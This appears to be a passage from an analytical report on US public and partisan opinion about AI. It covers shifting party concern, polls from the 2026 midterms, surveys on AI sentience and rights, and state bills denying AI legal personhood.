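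Some people may have changed parties instead of changing their minds. If each party had 100 voters and 10 worried Republicans traded places with 10 unworried Democrats, concern about AI would fall from its 2023 level of 59% to 49% among Republicans and rise from 46% to 56% among Democrats, which matches the actual change. But a tenth of each party would have had to switch within three years, and every switcher would have had to be a worried Republican or an unworried Democrat. Switching probably explains only a small part of the reversal.

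The parties also switched places on whether AI will reduce jobs, though only Democrats' views changed much. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought so.

### Polls around the midterms

Pollsters found larger party gaps in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. The table below draws on three polls. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives a figure from mid-September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a poll of 2,140 adults conducted later that month by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago. The remaining figures come from an October poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, covered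 in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI will increase economic inequality | ABC/Post | 66% | 36% | 30 points |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | ABC/Post | 80% | 54% | 26 points |
| Risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
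| Oppose a new data center in their community | ABC/Post | 81% | 58% | 23 points |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
| High risk that AI will cause human extinction | ABC/Post | 40% | 24% | 16 points |

All of these gaps are at least twice the size of the one Pew found in June. The parties may have moved further apart over the summer as candidates campaigned on AI. But over a third of Pew's respondents chose the middle answer, while nearly everyone in the ABC poll said AI was either good or bad for society, which could also explain some of the difference. None of the questions in the table repeats Pew's, so it is unclear how much of the difference reflects a change in opinion.

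The largest gap between the parties, on inequality, could be new. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, more than 4 in 10 people in each party expected AI to increase income inequality over the next five years. But ABC asked how high the risk was, and some people who expect a slight increase would not call it a high risk.

Most Republicans and most Democrats thought that AI was developing too fast and that the government was doing too little to regulate it, and most in both parties did not want a data center nearby. Most Democrats also thought AI was bad for society, while a slim majority of Republicans (51%) called it good.

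The first polls after the election focused on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports an exit poll in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Most voters who opposed having one in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) describes another exit poll, which gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, but Climate Power, the group that publicized it, has an interest in the result. *In Wake of Democrats’ Midterm Victory* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers a survey of 10,247 adults taken a week after the election. More people preferred the approach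 of congressional Democrats to President Trump's on six issues, but AI was not among the six. The October poll is therefore a better guide to how the parties view AI in general.

### Where the parties' voters agree

About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The shares were similar in both parties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm.

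In a June poll reported by Reuters (2026), 77% of respondents worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans opposed having a data center in their community. Voters may support the same limits on data center construction for different reasons, such as a Republican who wants to keep local electricity bills down and a Democrat who wants to protect the climate. Bales and Gabriel similarly describe how people with different beliefs can support the same rule.

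Neither party has won voters' trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans trusted their own party more on AI, and roughly 3 in 10 trusted neither.

These figures resemble those on race in 1960, when the two parties were almost level and most people saw no difference between them. The comparison is loose, because someone can see a clear difference between the parties on AI and still distrust both. But the 1960 figures show that voters can be this undecided about two parties a few years before an issue divides them.

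Other pollsters disagreed about which party was ahead. In mid-September, Republicans had a small advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll, as Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In ABC's October poll, Democrats led by 26% to 19%, after a roughly even result in April, but 49% still trusted neither party. Democrats may have been gaining, but if voters already thought of concern about AI as a Democratic position, the results would probably be more consistent.

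### Trump and the technology companies

Trump has given voters a clear cue on AI. In the summer of 2025 he announced a plan for American "global dominance" in AI that included cutting environmental regulations so that companies could build faster, according to Newsmax's *AP-NORC Poll* (2025). He has since called warnings about AI a "hoax" and resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would benefit.

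In the October ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. But this question partly measures loyalty to Trump, since people who like him may approve of his handling of almost anything. Support for building more data centers, one of his main AI policies, is a more useful measure. It was higher among MAGA Republicans (53%) than among all Americans (30%), but nearly half of MAGA Republicans still did not support it.

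Trump's return to office may explain the reversal, but the timing fits Democrats better than Republicans. Democratic concern was 46% in both 2023 and 2024, and its whole 10-point rise came after he returned. Democrats may have been reacting against a president they opposed rather than following their own leaders. Republican concern had already fallen by 4 points in 2024, before his return, and it fell by another 6 afterward. The early decline could be sampling error, but if it was real, the actions of his second administration can't explain it.

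The technology companies' closeness to Trump could have had a similar effect. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman had put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation. Democrats who saw technology executives alongside Trump might come to distrust AI as well as the executives.

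The alliance between Trump and AI companies is not complete, however. By the autumn of 2026, leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI systems were calling for a slowdown and Trump was refusing one. A lasting split should make Democrats less worried about AI if they distrust it mainly because its makers sided with Trump, but it should make little difference if their main worry is unemployment.

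### Jobs and the environment

Fear of job losses can explain only the Democratic half of the reversal. Democrats became much more likely to expect job losses after 2024, which may have contributed to their growing concern about AI. But Republicans' expectations hardly changed while their general concern fell. It's also unclear why only Democrats would have responded to the same economic news. They may be more exposed, since they are more likely to have college degrees and do the kind of office work that AI can take over. Or they may have become more willing to believe bad news about a technology that Trump promotes.

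Environmental concern also explains at most part of the switch. In September 2025, about half of Democrats and a third of Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment. A year later, the figures were about two-thirds and 4 in 10, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. The wider gap may help to explain why Democrats turned against AI. But environmental concern did not fall among Republicans, so it cannot explain why they became less worried about AI overall.

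Democrats already cared more than Republicans about the environment in 2021, when they were less worried than Republicans about AI. Since then, people have begun to connect AI with the electricity and water that data centers use. Americans now worry more about the environmental effects of AI than about those of some older industries. In 2026, 53% were highly concerned about the effects of AI, but only about 3 in 10 were highly concerned about those of meat production.

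Anything that happened after June 2026, including the executives' calls for a slowdown that autumn, came too late to affect the last result in Pew's series. But Trump's return to office, the data-center boom and the growing warnings about jobs all happened in the same two years, so timing cannot separate their effects. Worry also grew outside the Democratic Party. In the two years to December 2025, the share of voters who told Fox they were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points. It rose by 13 points among both liberals and voters under 30, by 10 in rural areas, and by 11 among independents, who had no party to follow.

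Pew's ideological breakdown does not show whether politicians caused the split either. Committed liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics closely, so on Zaller's theory they should be the first to hear politicians' cues and move apart. But liberals also care more about the climate, and conservatives more about competing with China, so they might have moved apart even if politicians had kept quiet. A panel study like Lenz's would show whether they learned Trump's position before they changed their own.

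A future Democratic president who promoted AI as enthusiastically as Trump has could provide a clearer test of why the parties changed places. If Democratic concern then fell while Republican concern rose, party loyalty would be the best explanation. If Democrats stayed worried, their reasons would probably have more to do with AI itself.

### Republicans who disagree with Trump

Republicans are getting mixed cues on AI. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who defended his state's ban on cultivated meat, has warned that unrestricted AI could bring "an age of darkness and deceit." WLRN's *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026) describes a bill he promoted that would have barred companion chatbots from talking to minors without their parents' consent and required them to remind users that they were not human.

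Florida's Republican-led Senate passed the bill, but the House, led by Republican Danny Perez, refused to consider it. DeSantis tried again in a special session in April 2026. Perez thought AI regulation should be left to the federal government, in line with an order Trump had issued against state AI laws. The Trump administration also contacted him to discourage the bill. Byron Donalds, the favorite to succeed DeSantis, had received $5 million from a pro-AI political fund the month before.

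Perez also opposed most of DeSantis's other ideas, so the bill might have struggled in the House even without pressure from Trump. The dispute shows that a prominent Republican was willing to break with the president on AI but could not easily bring his party with him.

Other Republicans had electoral reasons to break with Trump. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of respondents in late September preferred candidates who supported stricter AI safeguards. Less than two weeks before the midterms, some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from Trump's support for data centers, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech news article drawing on the Washington Post. AI had become an important issue in close races in Ohio and Michigan. Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate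 in Maine, campaigned on the risk that data centers would raise electricity prices.

According to Zaller's theory, voters would divide more sharply if Republican leaders were united, so the leaders' disagreement may be one reason about half of Republicans still side with most Democrats on several questions.

### Chance and the first people to take sides

All of these explanations give a reason why Democrats became the more worried party. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested a different possibility, that the side a party takes on a new issue depends partly on which of its members happen to speak first.

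The researchers recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned them to 10 separate groups, or "worlds." The first experiment had 2,271 participants, about 227 in each world. Participants saw up to 20 statements in random order and said whether they agreed with each. The statements covered subjects such as cryptocurrency and robot lawyers. The researchers chose subjects on which few people already had an opinion or knew their party's position.

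In eight of the worlds, the color of the statement showed participants which party had been more likely to agree so far: blue for Democrats, red for Republicans and purple for a tie. Each answer updated the color for the next person in that world. In the other two worlds, people answered without any information about the parties.

Seeing the colors made the parties disagree much more. Among people with a strong party identity, the average party gap was 29 points in the worlds with colors and about 10 in the worlds without. Among everyone else, the gaps were 21 and 8 points.

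On 13 of the 20 issues, the more supportive party also differed between worlds. In one world, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans disagreed, while the reverse was true in four others. When Macy and colleagues compared pairs of worlds, the more supportive party differed 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

The first few answers mattered a lot. The party gap among the first 10 people to respond to a statement had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came after them, so it could account for about 45% of the variation in the later gap (0.67 squared). The gap in the worlds without colors, which measured how much each statement appealed to each party to begin with, had a correlation of only 0.18 and could account for about 3%.

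In a second experiment, 2,310 people saw the same statements in a game. Before giving their own view, they chose an explanation for their party's position and predicted which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100. The prize seems to have weakened the influence of earlier answers, which Macy and colleagues had expected it to strengthen. The correlation with the first 10 answers fell to 0.42, while the correlation with the worlds without colors was 0.69. When people considered why a party might like an idea, their views depended more on the idea itself than on who had answered first.

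The experiments left out much of what happens in politics. Participants did not talk to each other, see news coverage or hear from campaigns or activists. The questions began by reminding them of their party, which may have encouraged them to answer as loyal members. Macy and colleagues accept that religious and ideological commitments shape opinion on issues such as reproductive rights. Their result applies to new questions on which people have weak views and know which way their party leans.

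The experiment also doesn't show that parties change sides later. Within each world, the researchers found no sign of the parties converging over time, and they designed the experiment so that an early lead would be hard to reverse. Participants saw only which party was ahead, so when a few people disagreed with their party, the next person usually still saw the same color. The results suggest that a party's first position can last even if it is partly accidental.

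Pew's surveys are evidence that party positions on a real issue can reverse. The early Republican lead in concern about AI did not last. This does not contradict the experiment, because hardly anyone in 2021 would have known that Republicans were the more worried party. Americans had answered separately, like the participants who saw no colors, so they had no party position to follow. By 2026, Trump publicly supported the industry and Democratic candidates were campaigning against data centers.

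Pew's results in both 2021 and 2023 suggested that Republicans would become the more cautious party on AI, but by 2025 the survey results contradicted that prediction. Any party gap on AI rights today may be just as poor a predictor of the parties' future positions, at least until voters have seen their own leaders take a side.

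## Do Democrats and Republicans differ on AI sentience and rights?

Liberals are slightly more willing than conservatives to protect AI systems when researchers ask them to assume that the systems can feel. Without that assumption, the difference nearly disappears. In a June 2026 poll, the same share of Democrats and Republicans thought that AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights.

### Ideology and the moral circle

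Research on the moral circle gives the main reason to expect a gap. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) argued that liberals extend their concern to larger, looser groups than conservatives do. In a survey of about 14,000 people, conservatives identified more with their country and liberals with all of humanity. Conservatives also preferred watching dots that stayed together in a fixed shape to dots that moved freely, which suggests the difference isn't only about policy.

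Waytz and colleagues tested whether the pattern extended beyond humans by asking 131 Americans to each divide 100 "moral units" among 16 groups. Nine of the groups were human, from immediate family to people on every continent. The other seven included mammals, plants, rocks and "all things in existence". More conservative participants tended to give a larger share to humans. The correlation was 0.32, so ideology accounted for about 10% of the variation.

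People with only 100 units to hand out must give less to others if they give more to whales. Waytz and colleagues therefore repeated the task with 263 people who could hand out as many units as they liked. The correlation fell to 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, and ideology no longer predicted how many units people gave to nonhumans in total. Those totals are hard to interpret because one person might hand out 10 units and another a number with dozens of zeros. Excluding the most extreme participant did not change the result.

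Neither version asked about AI. A computer program is neither an animal nor a natural object, so it fitted only the last group, which covered everything in existence. Someone who gave that group a few units may never have thought about whether a machine could suffer.

### The heatmap dispute

Waytz and colleagues also asked people to click on the ring that best marked the extent of their moral circle. In the two heatmaps of the results, which became a meme, the liberals' clicks lay further out. According to *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026), right-wing commentators and the Department of Homeland Security used the meme to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families. But the clicks showed how far people's concern reached, not how much of it went to their children.

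Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in three studies of 5,100 people in total, reported in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*. Their coauthor Liane Young had also worked on the 2019 paper. This time people rated each person, animal or thing separately, so a high score for one did not require a low score for another. Every ideological group put family and friends first. When people instead had 100 points to divide, liberals gave somewhat more to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends, who still came first.

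Law told Dolan that ideology often accounted for between 1% and 3% of the variation in concern for distant beings. Even an effect this small can matter in a vote. Suppose there are as many liberals as conservatives, and half of all voters support a measure. If ideology accounts for 1% of the variation in support, 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives are in favor, a gap of 10 points. At 3%, the gap is about 17 points.

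In one of the studies by Law and colleagues, 3,201 Americans rated supercomputers and other forms of AI, and conservatives showed slightly more moral concern for them than liberals did. If people treated AI systems like other distant beings, liberals should be somewhat more concerned. Dolan gives no figure for the difference between the two groups, so it may be tiny, and he mentions no difference in the later study that asked about "technological agents". But the result is a reason not to assume that people who care more about whales will also care more about machines.

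### Surveys that assume AI can feel

In *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults how much the law should protect nine groups, including AI capable of feeling pleasure and pain, "assuming its existence". On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave sentient AI an average of 50, compared with 73 for animals and 48 for corporations. About a third thought at least some sentient AI systems were "persons" whom the law should protect, and about a third thought sentient AI should be able to sue in some cases.

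Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did. The paper reports an effect of 47.9, which cannot be the difference made by one step on its seven-point political scale, because six steps would add up to about 287 points on a scale that stops at 100. A better estimate comes from the reported significance level, which in a sample of this size implies a correlation of about 0.13, so politics accounted for a little under 2% of the variation. That is within the range Law gave for other distant beings.

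The odds of supporting personhood rose by about 10% with each step toward the liberal end of the scale. If a third of centrists were in favor, support would be about 27% among strong conservatives and 40% among strong liberals. Martínez and Winter found no significant political difference in views about who should be able to sue, and they suggest that compassion has less influence on those views.

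Newer evidence comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023. The survey's late 2024 wave provides indirect evidence about politics. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people with a more liberal sample of 1,510 people from the online platform Prolific. It estimates how much of the difference between the two samples came from politics and how much from age, income and other characteristics.

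The Prolific group was less favorable to good treatment of sentient AI than the national sample, and would have been less favorable still if its politics had matched the national sample's. Since the Prolific group was more liberal, liberals must have been more favorable than conservatives with similar characteristics. The published averages imply a gap of about two-thirds of a point on a six-point scale between a very liberal and a very conservative person. Liberals were also more supportive of activism on behalf of sentient AI, by a similar amount.

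The same survey measured moral concern for AI in general, which hardly varied with politics. On a five-point scale, the implied difference between very liberal and very conservative people was about a tenth of a point, with conservatives showing more concern. All of these estimates are rough because they are based on rounded averages. But the last one agrees with the result Dolan reports, and it comes from the same people who differed over sentient AI.

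### The parties compared

The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) compares Democrats with Republicans, using a survey of 2,585 people that Noble Predictive Insights conducted for the news service in early June 2026. Among registered voters, 77% thought AI should always be a tool under human control, 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% were unsure. Support for eventual rights was 11% among Democrats, 11% among Republicans and 12% among independents who leaned toward neither party.

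The poll included 1,013 Democrats and 915 Republicans. With samples that large, chance would rarely produce or hide a difference of more than about 3 points. So the parties may differ slightly on this question, but far less than they do on abortion, or even than they once did on fur.

Many people had no good way to express their opinion, though. Someone might want humans to control AI and also want the law to punish anyone who tortured a system that could suffer. Respondents had to choose between AI as a tool and AI as a holder of rights. This person would probably choose the tool, and the results wouldn't show her concern about suffering.

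A poll for the campaign behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration has the same problem, but worse. In February 2026, 73% of 1,004 likely voters chose a statement that AI should not "get legal rights like people", and 13% chose the alternative (*AI Principles* (2026)). But the first statement also promised people control over their data and protection from manipulation, while the alternative warned that regulation would slow innovation and did not mention AI rights. A voter who wanted companies to delete her data would have chosen the first statement whatever she thought about AI rights.

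### Why the surveys seem to disagree

| Survey question | Does it assume AI can feel? | Political difference |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for AI (Martínez and Winter) | Yes | Liberals more favorable |
| Personhood for AI (Martínez and Winter) | Yes | Liberals more favorable |
| Right to bring a lawsuit (Martínez and Winter) | Yes | No significant difference |
| Treatment of sentient AI (Pauketat and colleagues) | Yes | Liberals more favorable |
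| Moral concern for AI in general (Pauketat and colleagues) | No | Almost none |
| Moral concern for supercomputers and other AI (Dolan) | No | Conservatives slightly more concerned |
| Eventual legal rights or personhood (The Center Square) | No | None between the parties |

The table suggests that overall support for treating AI well depends a lot on whether the AI is assumed to be sentient. In 2023, 56% of Americans agreed that AI systems deserve respect, and 71% agreed when the statement specified sentient ones. Specifying sentience also raised agreement that it is wrong to damage AI systems without their consent, from 46% to 65%. But it made little difference to support for campaigns against exploiting AI, which was 53% without the word "sentient" and 56% with it.

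If most people think that today's AI feels nothing, they see no victim to be concerned about in a question about AI in general. This could affect liberals more because it removes their reason to extend concern further than conservatives do. When the question describes a being that suffers, the familiar difference between their moral circles can appear. This explanation fits the 2024 AIMS results well because the same people answered both kinds of question. It would be even more convincing if the questions had been identical except for the word "sentient".

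Conservatives might also be more likely to reject the assumption, as many people seem to have done with Emma, the imaginary AI colleague, even though the experts agreed that she had feelings. If conservatives doubted such experts more than liberals did, a disagreement about facts would look like a disagreement about morality. The 2024 AIMS survey shows no sign of this for existing AI, since conservatives attributed slightly more mental capacity to it than liberals did. But someone could believe that a machine can think or feel a little and still not accept what an expert says about it.

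The surveys' results differ partly because ideology and party are different measures. Suppose the average Democrat is one and a half steps left of center on Martínez and Winter's scale, and the average Republican is one and a half steps right. If a third of centrists support personhood for sentient AI, about 37% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans would support it. The 13-point gap between strong liberals and strong conservatives would become a 7-point gap between the parties.

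Low support shrinks the gap further. A relationship that produces a 10-point gap when half the public is in favor produces only about a 6-point gap when 11% is in favor. But The Center Square's poll was large enough to detect a 6-point gap, so low support alone is unlikely to explain why it found none.

Martínez and Winter's survey and the AIMS results also date from 2024 or earlier, before most of the rise in Democrats' concern about AI. Democrats who have come to resent data centers and technology executives may be less inclined to give AI rights, even if they feel more sympathy than Republicans for anything that suffers. The two reactions could cancel out, but no survey has reported answers by party to the same question about sentient AI often enough to show whether they have.

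How researchers recruit participants may also matter. Martínez and Winter used Prolific, as did Law and colleagues for the study that included supercomputers. In late 2024, Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI than the national sample did, even though they were more liberal and had more experience with AI. Differences in politics, age and the other characteristics Pauketat and colleagues measured explained only about 4% of that gap. Results from Prolific may therefore misstate how much Americans care about AI, although it's less clear that they exaggerate the difference between liberals and conservatives.

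### Age, race and experience with AI

Age and race divided voters more than party did in The Center Square's poll. Support for eventual rights or personhood was 21% among people aged 18 to 29 and 24% among Black respondents. If Black voters were an eighth of the sample, support among everyone else was about 9%, or 15 points lower. On a similar assumption, support was roughly 12 points higher among the young than among older respondents. Both groups still rejected the idea, and 62% of Black respondents thought AI should only ever be a tool.

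These differences may be hiding a small party gap. Black voters are much more likely to be Democrats than Republicans. If a fifth of Democrats are Black and 24% of those Black Democrats support eventual rights for AI, support among other Democrats would have to be about 8% for the party as a whole to be at 11%. Hardly any Republicans are Black, so support among other Republicans would still be close to 11%. White, Hispanic and Asian Republicans would then be slightly more open to AI rights than Democrats from the same groups.

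The Center Square does not explain why young and Black respondents were more favorable, and the poll had no question about their reasons. Young people may use AI more, or may expect to live long enough to meet systems very different from today's. Black Americans might be more wary of denying legal personhood to anyone, given the country's history. Support could grow in both parties if young people keep their views as they age, though people outgrow many opinions.

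Experience with AI matters as well. Anthis and colleagues found significant differences by age, gender and how often people interact with AI. In the 2024 survey, people who read or watched more about AI showed more moral concern for it, though they may have sought out such stories because they already cared. Still, this pattern fits a partisan split somewhat less well than it fits Birch's prediction that people will divide by their relationships with AI.

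### How settled these opinions are

Many Americans have not made up their minds about AI sentience. In late 2024, 35% of the national AIMS sample thought sentient AI was possible, 25% thought it was not, and 40% were unsure. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults when AI would have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI already had such experiences and a 25% chance that it never would. Respondents' average confidence in their forecasts was 53% on a scale from 0% to 100%.

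Their answers also depended on how the question was asked. One group estimated the probability that AI would have subjective experience by certain dates, and their median for 2100 was 60%. A second group estimated the year by which that probability would reach certain levels, and their median year for 90% was 2075. The second group could not answer "never", which probably made their forecasts earlier. When Dreksler and colleagues combined each person's answers into a complete forecast, the typical dates in the two groups did not differ significantly. So people seem to have a rough idea of when sentient AI might arrive but little idea of how confident to be in it.

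Survey results differ even more on what to do about sentient AI. In 2023, 69% of AIMS respondents supported a ban on sentient AI. A year later, only 31% of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues agreed with an outright government ban on AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. AIMS offered no middle answer, and its published percentages leave out people with no opinion. Dreksler and colleagues offered both a middle answer and "I don't know". Many AIMS respondents who supported a ban would probably have chosen one of those options in the other survey.

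Brief interventions can also change opinions. Anthis and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gabriel Lima and coauthors asked more than 1,400 people about 11 possible rights for AI. Participants opposed most of them, but not protection from cruel treatment. The researchers then gave each person one of four short texts that corrected misconceptions about rights. Support rose, especially among people who read about nonhumans that already had legal rights and duties. The short game in which GPT-4 generated pleas not to be harmed also made people think it slightly more capable of suffering.

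Neither study shows whether the change lasted, or whether it would persist after people heard an opposing argument. For example, someone who became more supportive of AI rights after reading that companies have rights might become less supportive after learning that companies can use those rights to influence elections.

National support for giving legal rights to sentient AI was fairly stable between late 2021 (37%) and spring 2023 (38%), even though ChatGPT was released in between. Individual views may still have changed, since the total stays the same if as many people move toward AI rights as away from them. Many people are unsure whether sentient AI is even possible, so both parties probably still have voters who would follow cues from political elites.

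### A survey that could find the gap

A better survey would describe one AI system, such as a customer-service agent that complains of distress, to all respondents. A random half would also read that experts had concluded that the system could suffer. Everyone would then be asked whether the system can feel, whether the law should forbid causing it needless distress, and whether it should be a legal person, with "I don't know" as an option for each question. The survey would also record respondents' party, ideology, age, race and use of AI companions.

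A survey might find that Democrats are more willing than Republicans to forbid causing an AI needless distress, but only when experts say the system can suffer. If both parties believed the experts equally, they would be disagreeing about what people owe to a machine that feels. If Republicans didn't believe the experts, the disagreement would be more like the one over climate change. Asking about needless distress and personhood separately would also show whether voters who reject legal rights for AI would accept more limited protections.

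Such a survey would need far more than the 825 people Dreksler and colleagues surveyed. When about half of people support a measure, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between the parties requires nearly 1,600 Democrats and 1,600 Republicans for each of the two versions of the description, or about 6,300 people in all. The same chance of detecting that the gap is 5 points wider in one version than in the other would require about 12,500.

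Researchers should also ask the same people again six months later. Suppose that 55% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans support protection both times, but a third of each party changed their answers in between. The 7-point gap would be real, but many respondents would not have a settled view for their party to reinforce.

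## Which side politicians and public figures have taken on AI personhood

Republicans have led the effort to deny AI systems legal personhood, and Democrats have done little to stop them. Most Democrats voted against the first two such laws, but those laws also covered animals, rivers and land. Bills about AI alone have since won votes from both parties.

### The state measures

Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills that ban AI personhood, declare that AI systems are not conscious, or include related provisions, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum post that examines all of the bills. The table covers seven of those states, plus Kentucky, where a Democrat announced a bill in September 2026.

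| State | Sponsor | Main provision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Tammy Nichols (R) | Denies personhood to AI, animals, nature and objects | House 50–17, Senate 30–5; law since 2022 |
| Utah | Walt Brooks (R) | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognize personhood for AI, animals, nature and objects | House 58–11, Senate 19–6; law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Michele Reneau and Mark Pody (R) | Excludes AI from the word "person" in state law | House 93–2, Senate 26–6; law since April 2026 |
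| Oklahoma | Cody Maynard (R) | Denies AI personhood | House 94–2; not law by September 2026 |
| Missouri | Mike Moon (R) | Declares AI non-sentient and bars it from marrying, owning property or managing a company | Not law by September 2026 |
| Ohio | Thaddeus Claggett (R) | Declares AI non-sentient and denies it personhood | Not law by September 2026 |
| Washington | Hunter Abell (R) | Denies legal status to AI, nature and other nonhuman entities | Not law by September 2026 |
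| Kentucky | Adrielle Camuel (D) | Confirms that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability | Planned for the 2027 session |

Ohio's bill will lapse if legislators do not pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends. Legislators in South Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin have introduced similar bills.

North Dakota also passed a law in 2023, which Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces to fears that digital systems would replace human government. The original bill would have prohibited personhood for AI, animals, nature and corporations, but legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person". AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts the result as a ban. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, does not, because a definition only guides how other laws are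 read. Tennessee's law is also a definition. Utah's goes further and bars courts, agencies and local governments from recognizing an AI system as a person.

### Rivers, cows and robots

The first bills had little to do with AI. Nichols told an Idaho committee that the agriculture industry had raised the issue with her because it feared animal personhood would interfere with its business. She also accused unnamed groups of using personhood to keep people from using natural resources.

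Her main example involving machines was a brothel in Texas that planned to use robots. She claimed that "they were getting ready to give workers' rights to those robots." Liebman, a law professor who works on animal rights, found no sign that anyone had suggested this. When a company announced the brothel in 2018, Houston's city council banned such businesses.

In Utah, a constituent suggested the bill to Brooks, who at first thought the idea was silly. He then read about lawyers and environmentalists who, in his view, were using personhood as a weapon. He compared the need to define a person with the need to define a boy and a girl. Several opponents of the bill wanted legal rights for the Great Salt Lake, which is drying up. One cited a survey in which 60% of Utahns supported protecting the lake this way.

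Democrats and Republicans clearly took opposite sides on the two bills. Liebman counts 162 Republican votes for them and 5 against, compared with 3 Democratic votes for and 34 against. His total of 39 votes against matches the four floor votes, but his total of 165 in favor is eight more than the 157 recorded. He may have counted eight Republican votes too many, though this hardly affects the pattern.

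Legislators had to accept or reject the whole list, so the two parties did not necessarily take opposite sides on AI. A Democrat who wanted the lake to have rights had a reason to vote no even if she thought robot rights were ridiculous, and a Republican who had never thought about AI had a reason to vote yes if he wanted to protect dairy farmers.

Idaho senator Grant Burgoyne said that personhood for AI, animals and objects struck him as "a little too 'woke.'" He was a Democrat, so the remark is poor evidence that the label had become a Republican cue.

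Washington's bill also grew out of a dispute over nature. In November 2024, voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later, Abell introduced his bill, which he called a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda." It listed AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. Tony Rost, who runs a group concerned with AI consciousness, notes in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri contain the same 11 categories, with definitions copied from Utah's law. The legislators who introduced these bills may not have thought much about every category.

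### Votes on AI alone

The Tennessee and Oklahoma votes are better evidence about AI, because those bills did not mention animals or rivers. In the Tennessee House, 93 members voted yes and Republicans hold 75 of the 99 seats, so at least 18 Democrats must have voted yes. In the Oklahoma House, where Republicans hold about 80 of 101 seats, at least a dozen Democrats must have voted for Maynard's bill.

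The Tennessee Senate may have split along party lines. PolicyRisk's *Tennessee SB 0837* records 26 votes for the bill and 6 against, and the chamber has six Democrats. Even if all six voted no, House Democrats disagreed with them two days later, so the party probably had no settled position.

The Senate had made the bill less controversial before voting on it. According to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the original version also excluded AI from the terms "life" and "natural person". It defined a natural person as a living member of the human species, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The amendment removed these definitions and left only the statement that "person" does not include AI, software or machines.

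A legal definition of human life could have drawn the bill into the dispute over abortion, where "personhood" is already a familiar word. Since the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion, state legislators have proposed 36 bills that would make fetuses legal persons, and at least six have passed. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines embryos and AI together and notes that Idaho, which denies AI personhood, has considered granting it to embryos from conception. A politician could easily defend both positions by arguing that human beings have a special status. But opposing personhood for embryos would not give a Democrat a reason to support it for machines.

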